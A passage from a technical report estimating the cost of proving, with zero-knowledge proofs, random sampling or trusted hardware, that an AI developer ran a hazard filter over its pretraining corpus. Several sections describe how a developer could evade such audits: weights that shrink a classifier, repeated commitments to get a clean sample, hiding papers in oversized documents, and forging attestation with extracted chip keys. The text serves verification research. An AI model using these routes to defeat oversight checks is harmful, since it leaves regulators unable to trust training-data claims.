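The fine-tuned classifier's size is unknown, but provers now exist for models with well over a billion parameters. The best known is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. It uses sumcheck for matrix products, a lookup argument called tlookup for the non-linear steps, and a separate protocol, zkAttn, for attention. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone because earlier systems had mostly proved much smaller image networks.

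zkLLM's developers reported 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cite this result in arguing that full proofs of large models still appear infeasible.

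For Llama-2-7B, a model about half the size, Xia and colleagues measured 33.6 seconds for an input of 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. These times cover just one of the model's 32 layers. Multiplying the 2,048-token time by 32 gives about 25.5 minutes for the whole model, 1.9 times the developers' time for 13 billion parameters.

Part of this difference probably comes from the software and hardware. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public release of zkLLM with made-up weights on a slower version of the A100 card. They present their estimate as context, not as a replication.

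The reworked release also does not tie the values of the weights to the claim, and Xia and colleagues found that its proofs still verified after they changed those values. A developer could therefore commit to a good hazard classifier and run a useless one. This flaw is in this version of the code, and a filter proof would need a prover without it.

### Faster provers, and what their times leave out

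*zkLLMPoT* reports shorter times on the same type of 40-gigabyte card. For 512 tokens, it reports 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Its system lets auditors choose test sequences and receive a proof of how well a secret model predicts them. A holdout-loss filter would need the same calculation for two models, so this is close to half of the filter's work. However, the auditor knows the test sequences, while a filter proof has to keep the documents secret.

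The researchers got these times by benchmarking each kind of operation separately, on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results for each model. They estimated some of the times from curves fitted to other measurements. The totals exclude the commitment to the model's weights, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for 13 billion. A developer makes this commitment only once per classifier, so the time it takes is negligible when spread over a whole corpus.

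Two newer provers are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover from MoonMath.ai that handles Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. It proved a pass over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, or 0.023 seconds per token. After adjusting for the number of parameters, Solberg puts the prover at 40 to 64 times the speed of zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from using 31-bit numbers instead of roughly 255-bit ones.

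Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge and could leak information about the documents. They are also large, at 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and each takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg intends the current version for auditors and models with public weights, and plans to add a layer that would shrink the proofs and hide the data.

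The other new prover, FlashProve, comes from Anthropic and is zero-knowledge. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one Nvidia H100, working on 24 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its parts, and it uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token.

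By default, FlashProve checks only the most probable next token for each passage. That would be enough for a classifier that ends with "yes" or "no", as long as the developer removes a document whenever "yes" is more likely. Any other threshold would require a proof about the scores themselves.

The company Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, also on one H100. Xia and colleagues note that the source is a vendor's blog post without peer review. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, points out that the result comes from a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens and that the company labels it "alpha".

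| Prover | Model | Input in tokens | Hardware | Time per token | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, developers' figure | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100, 40 GB | 0.39 s | Approximates the non-linear steps |
| zkLLM, Xia and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 2,048 | A100, 40 GB | 0.75 s | Extrapolated from one layer; proof not tied to the weights |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 | A100, 40 GB | 0.08–0.11 s | Sum of separate benchmarks |
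| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 | A100, 40 GB | 0.26 s | Sum of separate benchmarks |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 0.009 s | Checks one token per passage by default |
| Attestable (company claim) | Gemma 4 31B | about 16,000 | H100 | 0.019 s | Alpha result without peer review |

The field is moving quickly. The fastest provers for models of about 30 billion parameters now take less time per token on a graphics processor than the provers for GPT-2 took on ordinary processors. The rows can't be ranked against each other, though, because the hardware, input lengths and claims differ.

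Other systems handle large models by proving less of the computation. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with a simpler version and leaves the scaling factors for attention and normalisation outside the proof, so the verifier has to accept them as given. A developer who could choose these factors freely might be able to push a hazardous document's score below the filter's threshold.

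*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) adapted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 for proving. The published times are for separate components on a single workstation. The step that encodes token positions took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours.

All these provers work with a whole-number version of the model, which behaves a little differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. The Qwen3 versions score within 1.7 points of the originals on two common tests. As with smaller classifiers, the developer would have to filter with the whole-number version from the start.

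### 104 times the parameters, 8.3 times the proving time

In *zkLLMPoT*, a model with 13 billion parameters took 130.6 seconds to prove and one with 125 million took 15.7 seconds. The larger model has 104 times as many parameters but took 8.3 times as long, slightly less than the square root of 104 (about 10).

Sumcheck proves the matrix products, which contain nearly all the parameters, fairly quickly. For the models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the matrix products outside attention took only 4 to 6 seconds to prove. Softmax took 56–64% of the total proving time because each attention head has a weight for every pair of tokens, which makes 262,144 weights per head for 512 tokens.

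The number of heads grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), while OPT and Llama models with 13 billion parameters have 1,600 (40 layers of 40). This 11-fold increase is close to the 8.3-fold rise in proving time. The number of parameters grows faster because doubling the length of a model's vectors quadruples the size of each parameter matrix but typically only doubles the number of heads.

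If this explanation is right, proving time should follow the number of parameters more closely when the input is short, because there are then few pairs of tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* reports proving times for GPT-2 with inputs of only 16 tokens. The small version, with 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds, and the large one, with 774 million, took 526 seconds. The large version took 5 times as long with 6.2 times the parameters. The prover and hardware were different, so this is only suggestive.

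The time needed to prove fine-tuning also grows more slowly than model size. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving one training step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, so about four times the parameters took twice as long. When Xia and colleagues ran the same prover, opening the commitment to the weights took 11.5 seconds for 7 billion parameters and 12.4 seconds for 13 billion.

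Sable's results for two Qwen3 models support the same conclusion. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The second model therefore takes much less computation to run, but its proof took only 30% less time (84.7 seconds against 121.8).

The square-root pattern probably doesn't continue indefinitely. If the matrix products took 5 seconds at 1.3 billion parameters and their time grew in proportion to the parameter count, they would take 50 seconds at 13 billion and 500 seconds at 130 billion, where they would take longer than attention. Proving time would then rise almost as fast as the number of parameters.

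Proving time also depends on sequence length. Sable needed 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total. A developer can save proving time by splitting long documents into chunks, though a classifier that sees less context may make more mistakes.

### Choosing between a small and a large classifier

Requiring proof that the filter ran reduces the price ratio between a large and a small classifier but increases the gap in dollars. Suppose a large classifier costs $1 to run on a batch of text. With Sable, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so it would cost about $45. A classifier with 1/104 of the parameters would cost about one cent to run, and its proof would cost about $5.40 if proving time followed the pattern in *zkLLMPoT*.

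| | Small classifier | Large classifier | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | $0.01 | $1.00 | 104 | $0.99 |
| Running and proving | $5.43 | $46.00 | 8.5 | $40.57 |

The example combines two provers with different input lengths, so the exact numbers mean little. But if a developer must prove that its filter ran, and has already accepted the cost of doing so for a small classifier, switching to one a hundred times larger multiplies its cost by much less than it would without the proof.

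These results suggest that proving classifiers the size of ModernBERT could be much faster. On a server processor, proving ModernBERT-Large would take an estimated one to two seconds per token. Scaling down from Sable's time for 32 billion parameters gives 0.3 milliseconds if proving time is proportional to size, or about 3 milliseconds if it follows the *zkLLMPoT* pattern. Nobody has measured this, and a zero-knowledge version would take somewhat longer.

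Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier scanned the entire corpus without a blocklist in front of it. Regardless of the classifier's size, a proof would therefore have to cover every retained document, not only those that a word search had flagged. With FlashProve, one commitment can also serve at most 688,127 batches if the weights are to stay secret. At 24 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, that is about 17 billion tokens, so a corpus of 500 billion tokens would need about 30 commitments to the same classifier.

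A verifier shouldn't treat a classifier's size as evidence of its quality. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's full architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the committed weights did produce the output. This would be harmless in a hazard filter if the smaller computation caught the hazard text, but only testing the filter could show that.

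Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether a large classifier is worth $40 more. The large model in their study followed instructions and the small one learned from labelled examples, so the difference in performance could be due to training rather than size. They also never pretrained a model on data that Sonnet alone had filtered. Fine-tuning a large and a small classifier on the same labelled documents, then training a model on the output of each, would separate the two effects. The large classifier would have to scan a whole pretraining corpus, but a modest test model's corpus could be small enough to make this affordable.

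## The four filters compared on one corpus

The proving times for the four kinds of filter are per token and come from different models and machines. Multiplying them by the size of a real corpus gives totals that a developer could budget for. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus suits this because they describe it in detail. It has about 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents. One full training run, including the 50 billion annealing tokens, took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100s.

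### Assumptions

The totals assume that the proof covers all 500 billion tokens, although it covers only the retained documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

They also assume that time per token doesn't depend on document length, but short inputs take much longer per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, an eightfold increase in input, from 4 to 32 tokens, multiplied proving time by only about 1.8. The average document here has about 1,220 tokens, and most of the neural provers' times were measured on inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, so the mismatch is modest if the developer proves short documents in groups.

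The totals convert server and GPU time to dollars at $6.25 per server-hour, the price Raymond and colleagues paid for the zkreg virus-signature proofs, and $3 per GPU-hour, which is a guess. At that price, the training run cost about $47,000. The totals leave out the verifier's time, one-off work such as committing to a classifier's weights, and any saving from sampling or trusted hardware.

For filters based on words, the low estimate is the number of values the developer has to commit to, multiplied by 1.7 microseconds. The high estimate for the blocklist is based on the time zkreg took per character of text, which comes to about 920 microseconds per token on one server, or 46 times the low estimate. Nobody has timed a comparable system for fastText or n-gram matching, so their high estimates are also 46 times their low ones. For fastText, the high estimate starts from the slower, word-based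 version.

For neural classifiers, the high estimates of proving time come from zkLLM and *zkLLMPoT*, which reuses zkLLM's elliptic-curve code. zkLLM takes 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* reports 58.8 seconds for 512 tokens with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, or 0.115 seconds per token. Interpolating between the smallest and largest models in *zkLLMPoT* gives about 0.052 seconds per token for a model the size of ModernBERT-Large.

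The low estimates use FlashProve's 0.009 seconds per token for a model with about 16 billion active parameters, scaled down in proportion to model size. This scaling favors small classifiers. If proving time fell with model size as slowly as it does in *zkLLMPoT*, ModernBERT would take seven or eight times as long as the low estimate. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its fine-tuned classifier, so the table uses an assumed size of 1.3 billion parameters.

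### What each proof would cost

At zkLLM's speed of 0.39 seconds per token, proving that a 13-billion-parameter classifier ran on 500 billion tokens would take 54 million GPU-hours. That is about 3,500 times the GPU-hours of the training run, and would take O'Brien and colleagues' 128 GPUs 48 years. At the 0.019 seconds per token that the company Attestable claims for a 31-billion-parameter model, the total would be 2.6 million GPU-hours, still more than two years on the same machines.

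The two-stage filter needs a neural proof only for the documents that the blocklist flagged and ModernBERT then kept at a threshold of 0.5. These documents hold an assumed 37 billion tokens in the low estimate and 78 billion in the high estimate. The blocklist search covers the other 375.4 million retained documents.

| Filter | Time per token, low | Time per token, high | Total, low | Total, high |
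|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 9 µs | 1.2 ms | 1,250 server-hours ($8,000) | 166,000 server-hours ($1.0 million) |
| N-gram matching | 12 µs | 0.55 ms | 1,700 server-hours ($10,000) | 77,000 server-hours ($480,000) |
| Blocklist | 20 µs | 0.92 ms | 2,800 server-hours ($17,000) | 128,000 server-hours ($800,000) |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | as for each stage | as for each stage | 2,500 server-hours and 2,300 GPU-hours ($23,000) | 105,000 server-hours and 1.1 million GPU-hours ($4.0 million) |
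| ModernBERT on everything | 0.22 ms | 52 ms | 31,000 GPU-hours ($92,000) | 7.2 million GPU-hours ($22 million) |
| Small fine-tuned language model | 0.73 ms | 115 ms | 100,000 GPU-hours ($300,000) | 16 million GPU-hours ($48 million) |
| Large language model | 9 ms | 390 ms | 1.25 million GPU-hours ($3.8 million) | 54 million GPU-hours ($163 million) |

Proving could take more GPU-hours than the high estimates, because measurements of the same prover can differ widely. Anchuri and colleagues report 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, while Xia and colleagues' measurement of a single layer implies about 25.5 minutes for the whole model. If both inputs had 2,048 tokens, the corpus would take 26 million GPU-hours at the first speed and 104 million at the second.

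Xia and colleagues also ran DeepProve on a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, fewer than ModernBERT-Large has. Proving 1,024 tokens took 1,278 seconds on an A100, or 1.25 seconds per token. At that speed, the whole corpus would take 173 million GPU-hours, three times zkLLM's total for a model 48 times as large. The choice of prover can therefore affect proving time more than the size of the classifier does.

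The low end is just as uncertain. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable also claims 77 tokens per second when it processes four sequences of about 4,000 tokens together, which would cut the total to 1.8 million GPU-hours. But the company hasn't published a wall-clock proving time, named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test.

### The same proofs for a larger model

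O'Brien and colleagues' model has only 6.9 billion parameters, so the proofs take more compute relative to training than they would at a large developer. The compute needed to prove a filter ran depends on the corpus and the filter, while training compute also grows with the size of the model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and $60–120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B. At six operations per parameter per token, that much compute corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens, 31 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. The next table multiplies the earlier totals by 31 and compares them with a training cost of $100 million.

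| Filter | Proving cost, low | Proving cost, high | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | $0.5 million | $25 million | 0.5–25% |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | $0.7 million | $126 million | 0.7–126% |
| ModernBERT on everything | $2.9 million | $680 million | 3–680% |
| Large language model | $117 million | $5 billion | 117–5,000% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verifying a training run is economically rational only if it adds no more than a single-digit percentage to the run's cost. At the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, every filter here except the large language model would meet that standard by the low estimates, but none would by the high estimates. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, even the low estimate for fastText is 17% of the training cost.

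### Quality and cost side by side

The next table adds figures for each filter's quality. A blank cell means no figure is available. The running costs for neural filters are estimates based on two operations per parameter per token, at the speed the H100s reached in training. They could be far too low. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took 2,880 GPU-hours, but the same calculation for ModernBERT gives about 38.

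Chen and colleagues published F1 scores but not recall or precision. An F1 score still sets a minimum for both. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is 100%, in which case F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall). For an F1 of 0.96, recall must therefore be at least 0.96 ÷ 1.04, or 92%, and the same minimum applies to precision.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Running cost | Proving cost | Source and quality of evidence |
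|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram matching | | | | $10,000–480,000 | No published test as a hazard filter |
| FastText | | | Orders of magnitude below the small language model | $8,000–1.0 million | Chen and colleagues; F1 below 0.94 on synthetic text, no training run |
| Blocklist | 98% | 44–58% | Processor time only | $17,000–800,000 | O'Brien and colleagues; large test set, but in vocabulary that suits the list |
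| Blocklist, then ModernBERT | At most 98% | | 2,880 GPU-hours | $23,000–4.0 million | O'Brien and colleagues; training runs, but no test scores for the classifier |
| ModernBERT on everything | | | About 200 GPU-hours | $92,000–22 million | No published test |
| Small fine-tuned language model | At least 89% | At least 89% | About 650 GPU-hours | $300,000–48 million | Chen and colleagues; synthetic test, plus training runs on real data |
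| Large prompted language model | At least 92% | At least 92% | About 6,500 GPU-hours for 13 billion parameters | $3.8–163 million | Chen and colleagues; synthetic test, no training run with this filter alone |

Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the large model. It may have many more than 13 billion parameters, which would make both of its costs higher.

### Where the large jump lies

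Proving cost rises sharply when a neural network has to read every token. In dollars, proving ModernBERT on everything costs only about 5 times as much as proving a blocklist at the low end, and 27 times as much at the high end. But the blocklist estimates are based on ordinary processors, while the ModernBERT estimates are based on GPUs with software that specialists have spent years improving.

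The amount of proving work gives a fairer comparison. A blocklist proof commits to about 12 numbers per token. An encoder the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, about a third the size of ModernBERT-Large, needs about 37,000 lookups per token for its activation functions alone. The second figure is about 3,000 times the first. A blocklist prover written for GPUs would probably widen the gap in dollars.

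Proving time jumps again from ModernBERT to a large language model. At the low end it increases 41-fold, but this follows from assuming that proving time is proportional to model size. At the high end, where the times for different sizes come from closely related provers, it increases about 7.5-fold.

Neither jump clearly separates weak filters from strong ones. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored about the same on WMDP whether the data was filtered with the blocklist alone or in two stages. In Anthropic's experiment, adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the small classifier made the filter less effective at removing weapons knowledge. No published experiment shows a more expensive neural filter removing more hazard text from a web corpus than a blocklist.

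The neural stage adds precision. The neural proofs for the 30.7 million flagged documents that ModernBERT kept would cost between $7,000 and $3.4 million, or about $0.20 to $43 per million tokens kept. Training the model cost about $0.09 per million tokens, so even the low estimate is about twice the cost of training on the same text, though specialist biology may be worth that to a developer.

### Do cheap filters lose recall or precision?

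The blocklist lost precision because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. A ten-word n-gram filter also takes little compute, but it removes little besides copies of known hazard text, so its precision should be high and its recall poor. Anthropic's named-entity filter is designed to cover only some kinds of harm. If a filter has an adjustable threshold, as fastText does, the developer can choose which kind of error to accept, and a more accurate filter lets them accept fewer errors.

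The blocklist's recall on ordinary web text is still unknown, so it may have lost recall as well as precision.

### Why the recall figures cannot be ranked

The blocklist's 98% recall doesn't show that it is a better filter than Anthropic's large classifier, which has a guaranteed minimum recall of 92%, because the two were tested on different text. O'Brien and colleagues measured recall on biology papers, rewrites of them and flagged web pages. Chen and colleagues used a language model's answers to exam questions on several kinds of weapons. Rathi and Radford's token classifiers looked for medical text, which is not hazardous, and had F1 scores between about 0.79 and 0.89.

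The labels differ too. O'Brien and colleagues labelled papers by the collection they came from and used Llama to label web pages. Chen and colleagues treated any answer to a WMDP question as harmful. A paper on vaccine design could be hazardous under one rule and harmless under the other.

The scores also depend on which documents are in the test set. The blocklist's F1 score was 0.73 on the WMDP documents and 0.61 when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages. That difference of 0.12 is six times the gap between Anthropic's two best classifiers. A filter that removed every document would score 0.60 on the WMDP documents, because 43% of them count as hazardous, and 0.53 on the larger set. Any comparison should report this baseline.

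The blocklist would probably do worse on short text, because its rule requires two listed terms and a short answer to an exam question may contain only one. Its recall on Anthropic's test could therefore be much lower than 98%. ModernBERT, which was trained on papers, lectures, articles and web pages, might also do worse on text in other formats.

### A test that could rank the filters

A fair test needs one corpus, one written definition of hazard text and one set of labelled training documents. O'Brien and colleagues' 198,184 labelled documents could be used to build the blocklist's vocabulary and to train fastText, ModernBERT, a small language model and a large one. A prompted model would get the written definition. Training the small and large models on the same labels would show whether size helps. Each paper and all its rewrites should stay on the same side of the train-test split,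 as they did in O'Brien and colleagues' work.

They should then set every filter to remove the same share of the corpus, perhaps 1% and then 5%. With the developers' own thresholds, the filter that removes the most would usually have the best recall. Matching the shares shows how much hazard text each filter catches for a given loss of data. They can vary the blocklist's threshold too, by requiring more terms or a higher density of them.

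Ranking the filters by recall is easier than measuring their recall on the web, which looks difficult because hazard text is rare. Researchers can pool every document that at least one filter removes and have experts label a random sample from the pool. Every filter missed the hazard documents outside the pool, so those documents lower each filter's recall in the same proportion and don't change the ranking.

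If 11.4% of the pool is hazard text, the share that Llama found among flagged pages, a sample of 20,000 documents would contain about 2,280 hazard documents. If one filter caught 92% of these and another caught 95%, and the two disagreed on 8%, the difference would be about 68 documents with a standard error of about 14, which is enough to rank the filters. At two minutes per document, experts would need about 670 hours to label the sample. To estimate recall itself, they would also need to label a sample from outside the pool.

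The random sample would contain few translations, misspellings or plain-language explanations, so the researchers should test the filters on a separate set of these. They should keep this set private, or developers could tune their filters to it.

Chen and colleagues' F1 scores failed to predict which filter would work, so the researchers would also have to train a model on each filter's output. Testing the blocklist, the four trained classifiers and the prompted model at two removal rates each would take 12 runs, plus one for an unfiltered model. At 15,632 GPU-hours each, the 13 runs would take about 203,000 GPU-hours and cost about $610,000, well above the $476,000 computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' whole study. Using a model a quarter of the size would cut both totals to roughly a quarter and leave money for repeated runs, which would reduce the noise in the WMDP scores.

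Comparing the proving times would take much less computation. A sample of 1,000 average documents has about 1.2 million tokens, which would take about 130 GPU-hours even at zkLLM's 0.39 seconds per token. The researchers could prove each filter's run on the same documents and the same card, with every proof zero-knowledge and tied to the committed weights. They would first have to write GPU provers for the blocklist and fastText filters, since neither exists.

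## Cheaper ways to prove a strong filter

Proving that a large language model read O'Brien and colleagues' whole corpus would take about 80 times the GPU-hours of the training run, by the lowest estimate. A developer can greatly reduce this work by proving the filter on only some documents, relying on special hardware, building a classifier that is easier to prove, or offering statistical evidence. It can also prove properties of the filter or the trained model that don't depend on the size of the corpus.

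### Proving a random sample

The developer first commits to the corpus and the filter. The verifier then picks documents at random, and the developer proves only that those documents passed. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could clean up those documents and leave the rest.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the retained documents should have been removed under the committed filter. One random pick misses all of them with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent picks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

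*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Solving for *k* gives the sample size, *k* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*). When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so 99% detection takes about 4.6 ÷ *f* documents and 95% takes about 3 ÷ *f*.

If the developer wrongly kept 10,000 documents out of 410 million, *f* is 0.0000244 and the sample size *k* is about 189,000. The sampled documents hold about 230 million tokens. Proving that a large classifier ran on them would take 580 GPU-hours at FlashProve's 0.009 seconds per token, or 25,000 at zkLLM's 0.39 seconds. That would cost $1,700 to $75,000, compared with $3.8 million to $163 million for the whole corpus.

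| Documents wrongly kept | Sample for 99% detection | Share of corpus | GPU-hours, large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 million (the filter never ran) | 480 | 0.0001% | 1.5–63 |
| 100,000 | 18,900 | 0.005% | 58–2,500 |
| 10,000 | 189,000 | 0.05% | 580–25,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 million | 0.5% | 5,700–250,000 |
| 100 | 18.5 million | 4.5% | 56,000–2.4 million |
| 1 | 406 million | 99% | 1.2–54 million |

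(The formula lets the same document come up twice. The table assumes that it can't, which only matters in the last two rows.)

The first row uses ModernBERT's removal rate at a threshold of 0.5. At that rate, a developer who skipped the filter altogether would almost certainly fail a check of only 480 documents. After that, each tenfold drop in violations requires a sample about ten times as large, until the verifier is checking nearly every document.

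If the blocklist's recall on the web is 99%, it already lets through about 38,000 hazard documents without anyone cheating. A verifier therefore seems to have little reason to go far enough down the table to look for 1,000 violations, because the filter's own misses do more harm. Deliberate cheating is a better reason to worry about small numbers, since a cheat would keep the most useful documents. Someone who put all 24,453 of the WMDP forget papers back into the corpus would face a 99% chance of detection from a sample of about 77,000, but a few hundred carefully chosen papers would probably go undetected. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from few examples, which makes this more of a concern at the biggest developers.

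A cheat could also combine 10,000 hazardous papers into 100 enormous documents, so that a random sample of documents would almost never include one. To prevent this, the verifier should sample fixed-length chunks of text instead of whole documents.

Sampling also simplifies the commitment. When a proof covers the whole corpus, the developer has to commit to every token in a form that suits the proof, which takes one server about ten days by the earlier estimate. With a sample, the developer can commit to an ordinary hash of each document, and the proof recomputes only the hashes of the sampled documents.

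With a two-stage filter, the developer could prove the blocklist search on every document and sample only the documents it flags for the classifier. Any remaining violations would then be among the 30.7 million flagged documents, rather than all 410 million. If 10,000 of the flagged documents were violations, it would take about 14,000 samples to detect the problem. Proving ModernBERT on those samples would take roughly 500 GPU-hours at the high estimate, compared with 1.1 million for all the flagged documents.

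### Who picks the documents

A regulator can receive the commitment and then choose the sample itself, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't tell the developer its choice beforehand. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that removes the need for that trust. The developer registers its commitment with several independently run servers. A public randomness beacon, a network that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds, then determines the sample. The protocol uses the number published two rounds after the round in which the developer signed, so nobody knows it at registration. Each server signs a receipt, and anyone can check later that the developer opened the right documents.

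Registering the list is quick. Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds, using 67 bytes per item. At that rate, committing to a corpus of 410 million documents would take about 14 minutes and produce a 27-gigabyte list.

A fast proof also makes cheating easier. A developer could make many commitments to the same data, each with a trivial change such as a new dummy document, and publish only the one whose sample came out clean. With a 99% chance of detection per attempt, 69 attempts would give the developer an even chance of getting a clean sample, and at 14 minutes each they would take less than a day. To prevent this, the protocol has the verifier fix a name for the audit and a list of servers in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, so a second attempt fails as long as one of the servers is honest. After the sample is drawn, the verifier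 also asks the servers what they registered, because otherwise the developer could discard a bad sample, blame a server failure and start again under a new name.

Neither a full filter proof nor a sample can show that the developer didn't also train on data outside the committed corpus, such as a secret folder of virology papers. *OVIG* (2026) applies the same commit-then-sample order to training. The trainer commits to its intermediate states, then a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the run from the committed data. This would make it harder to use a secret folder, but the committee would have to see the model and the data for those stretches.

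### Hardware that signs for the filter

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the memory of the program inside it, hashes the program's code at launch, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote party can check the signature to learn which program is running, a process called attestation.

To run a hazard filter this way, the developer would load an agreed filtering program and its classifier into a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers both a processor and a GPU. The program would read the raw documents, drop the flagged ones, and output a commitment to the rest with a signed report. The verifier would check the signature and the code hash, so the developer would not have to prove the filter's arithmetic.

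The main cost is a slowdown, which depends heavily on the hardware and the software:

| Source | GPU | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Mozilla | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, tuned software | Single-GPU serving | Under 1% |
| Confidential.ai | Four or eight B200s, tuned software | 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5–3% |
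| Confidential.ai | B200s, standard software | Serving | 30–40% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower speed, while the table uses percentages of the normal speed. The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in small gaps, though each comparison used the same machine with the protection on and off.

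Asad and Grunseid found that the multiplications run at full speed and that communication causes the slowdown. Each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and GPUs have to encrypt what they send to each other. They list short outputs after long inputs among the slow cases, and a filter is an extreme example because it reads a whole document and outputs one score. But they attribute that slowness to traffic between GPUs, and a classifier small enough to fit on one GPU has no such traffic.

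Running a 13-billion-parameter classifier over the corpus takes roughly 6,500 GPU-hours. A 3% to 21% increase in running time adds 200 to 1,400 GPU-hours, or $600 to $4,100. That extra cost is about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the full cryptographic proof, and it pays for checking every document.

The assurance depends on the people who make and hold the chip. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, the verifier has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys. It also has to trust that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the chip, and that the code inside the TEE is correct, since attestation identifies a program without showing that it works. Using a GPU means trusting Nvidia too.

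The condition about the host is the most awkward one for a filter audit. TEEs were designed for customers who distrust the operator of a rented machine. In a filter audit, the verifier distrusts the developer, who runs the machine and may own the building it is in.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both insert a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which the attacks exploit to extract secrets. Vendors don't claim their products resist such attacks, but *πCreds* (2026) points out that extracting the signing key this way makes attestation worthless. A developer with that key could sign a report for a filter that it never ran.

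*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root of the signing key from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone, so the attacker doesn't need physical access. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 GPU leaves its memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, but the next generation protects both.

*TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded sites, such as cloud providers' data centres, resist physical attacks better. A verifier could insist that the filter run at a site the developer doesn't control. It could also ask for cryptographic proofs that the filter ran on 480 random documents, which would take at most about 63 GPU-hours. A forged report would not help a developer who had skipped the filter pass this second check. The two checks fail for different reasons, so together they are much stronger than either alone.

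Attestation could also tie the corpus to the model if the training program ran in a TEE and reported which commitment its data matched. The measured slowdown of 10–13% comes from a single machine with eight GPUs, while O'Brien and colleagues used 128. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect but did not measure it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* argues that TEEs alone can't settle disputes over which data a trainer used and proposes combining them with proofs.

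### Classifiers built for proving

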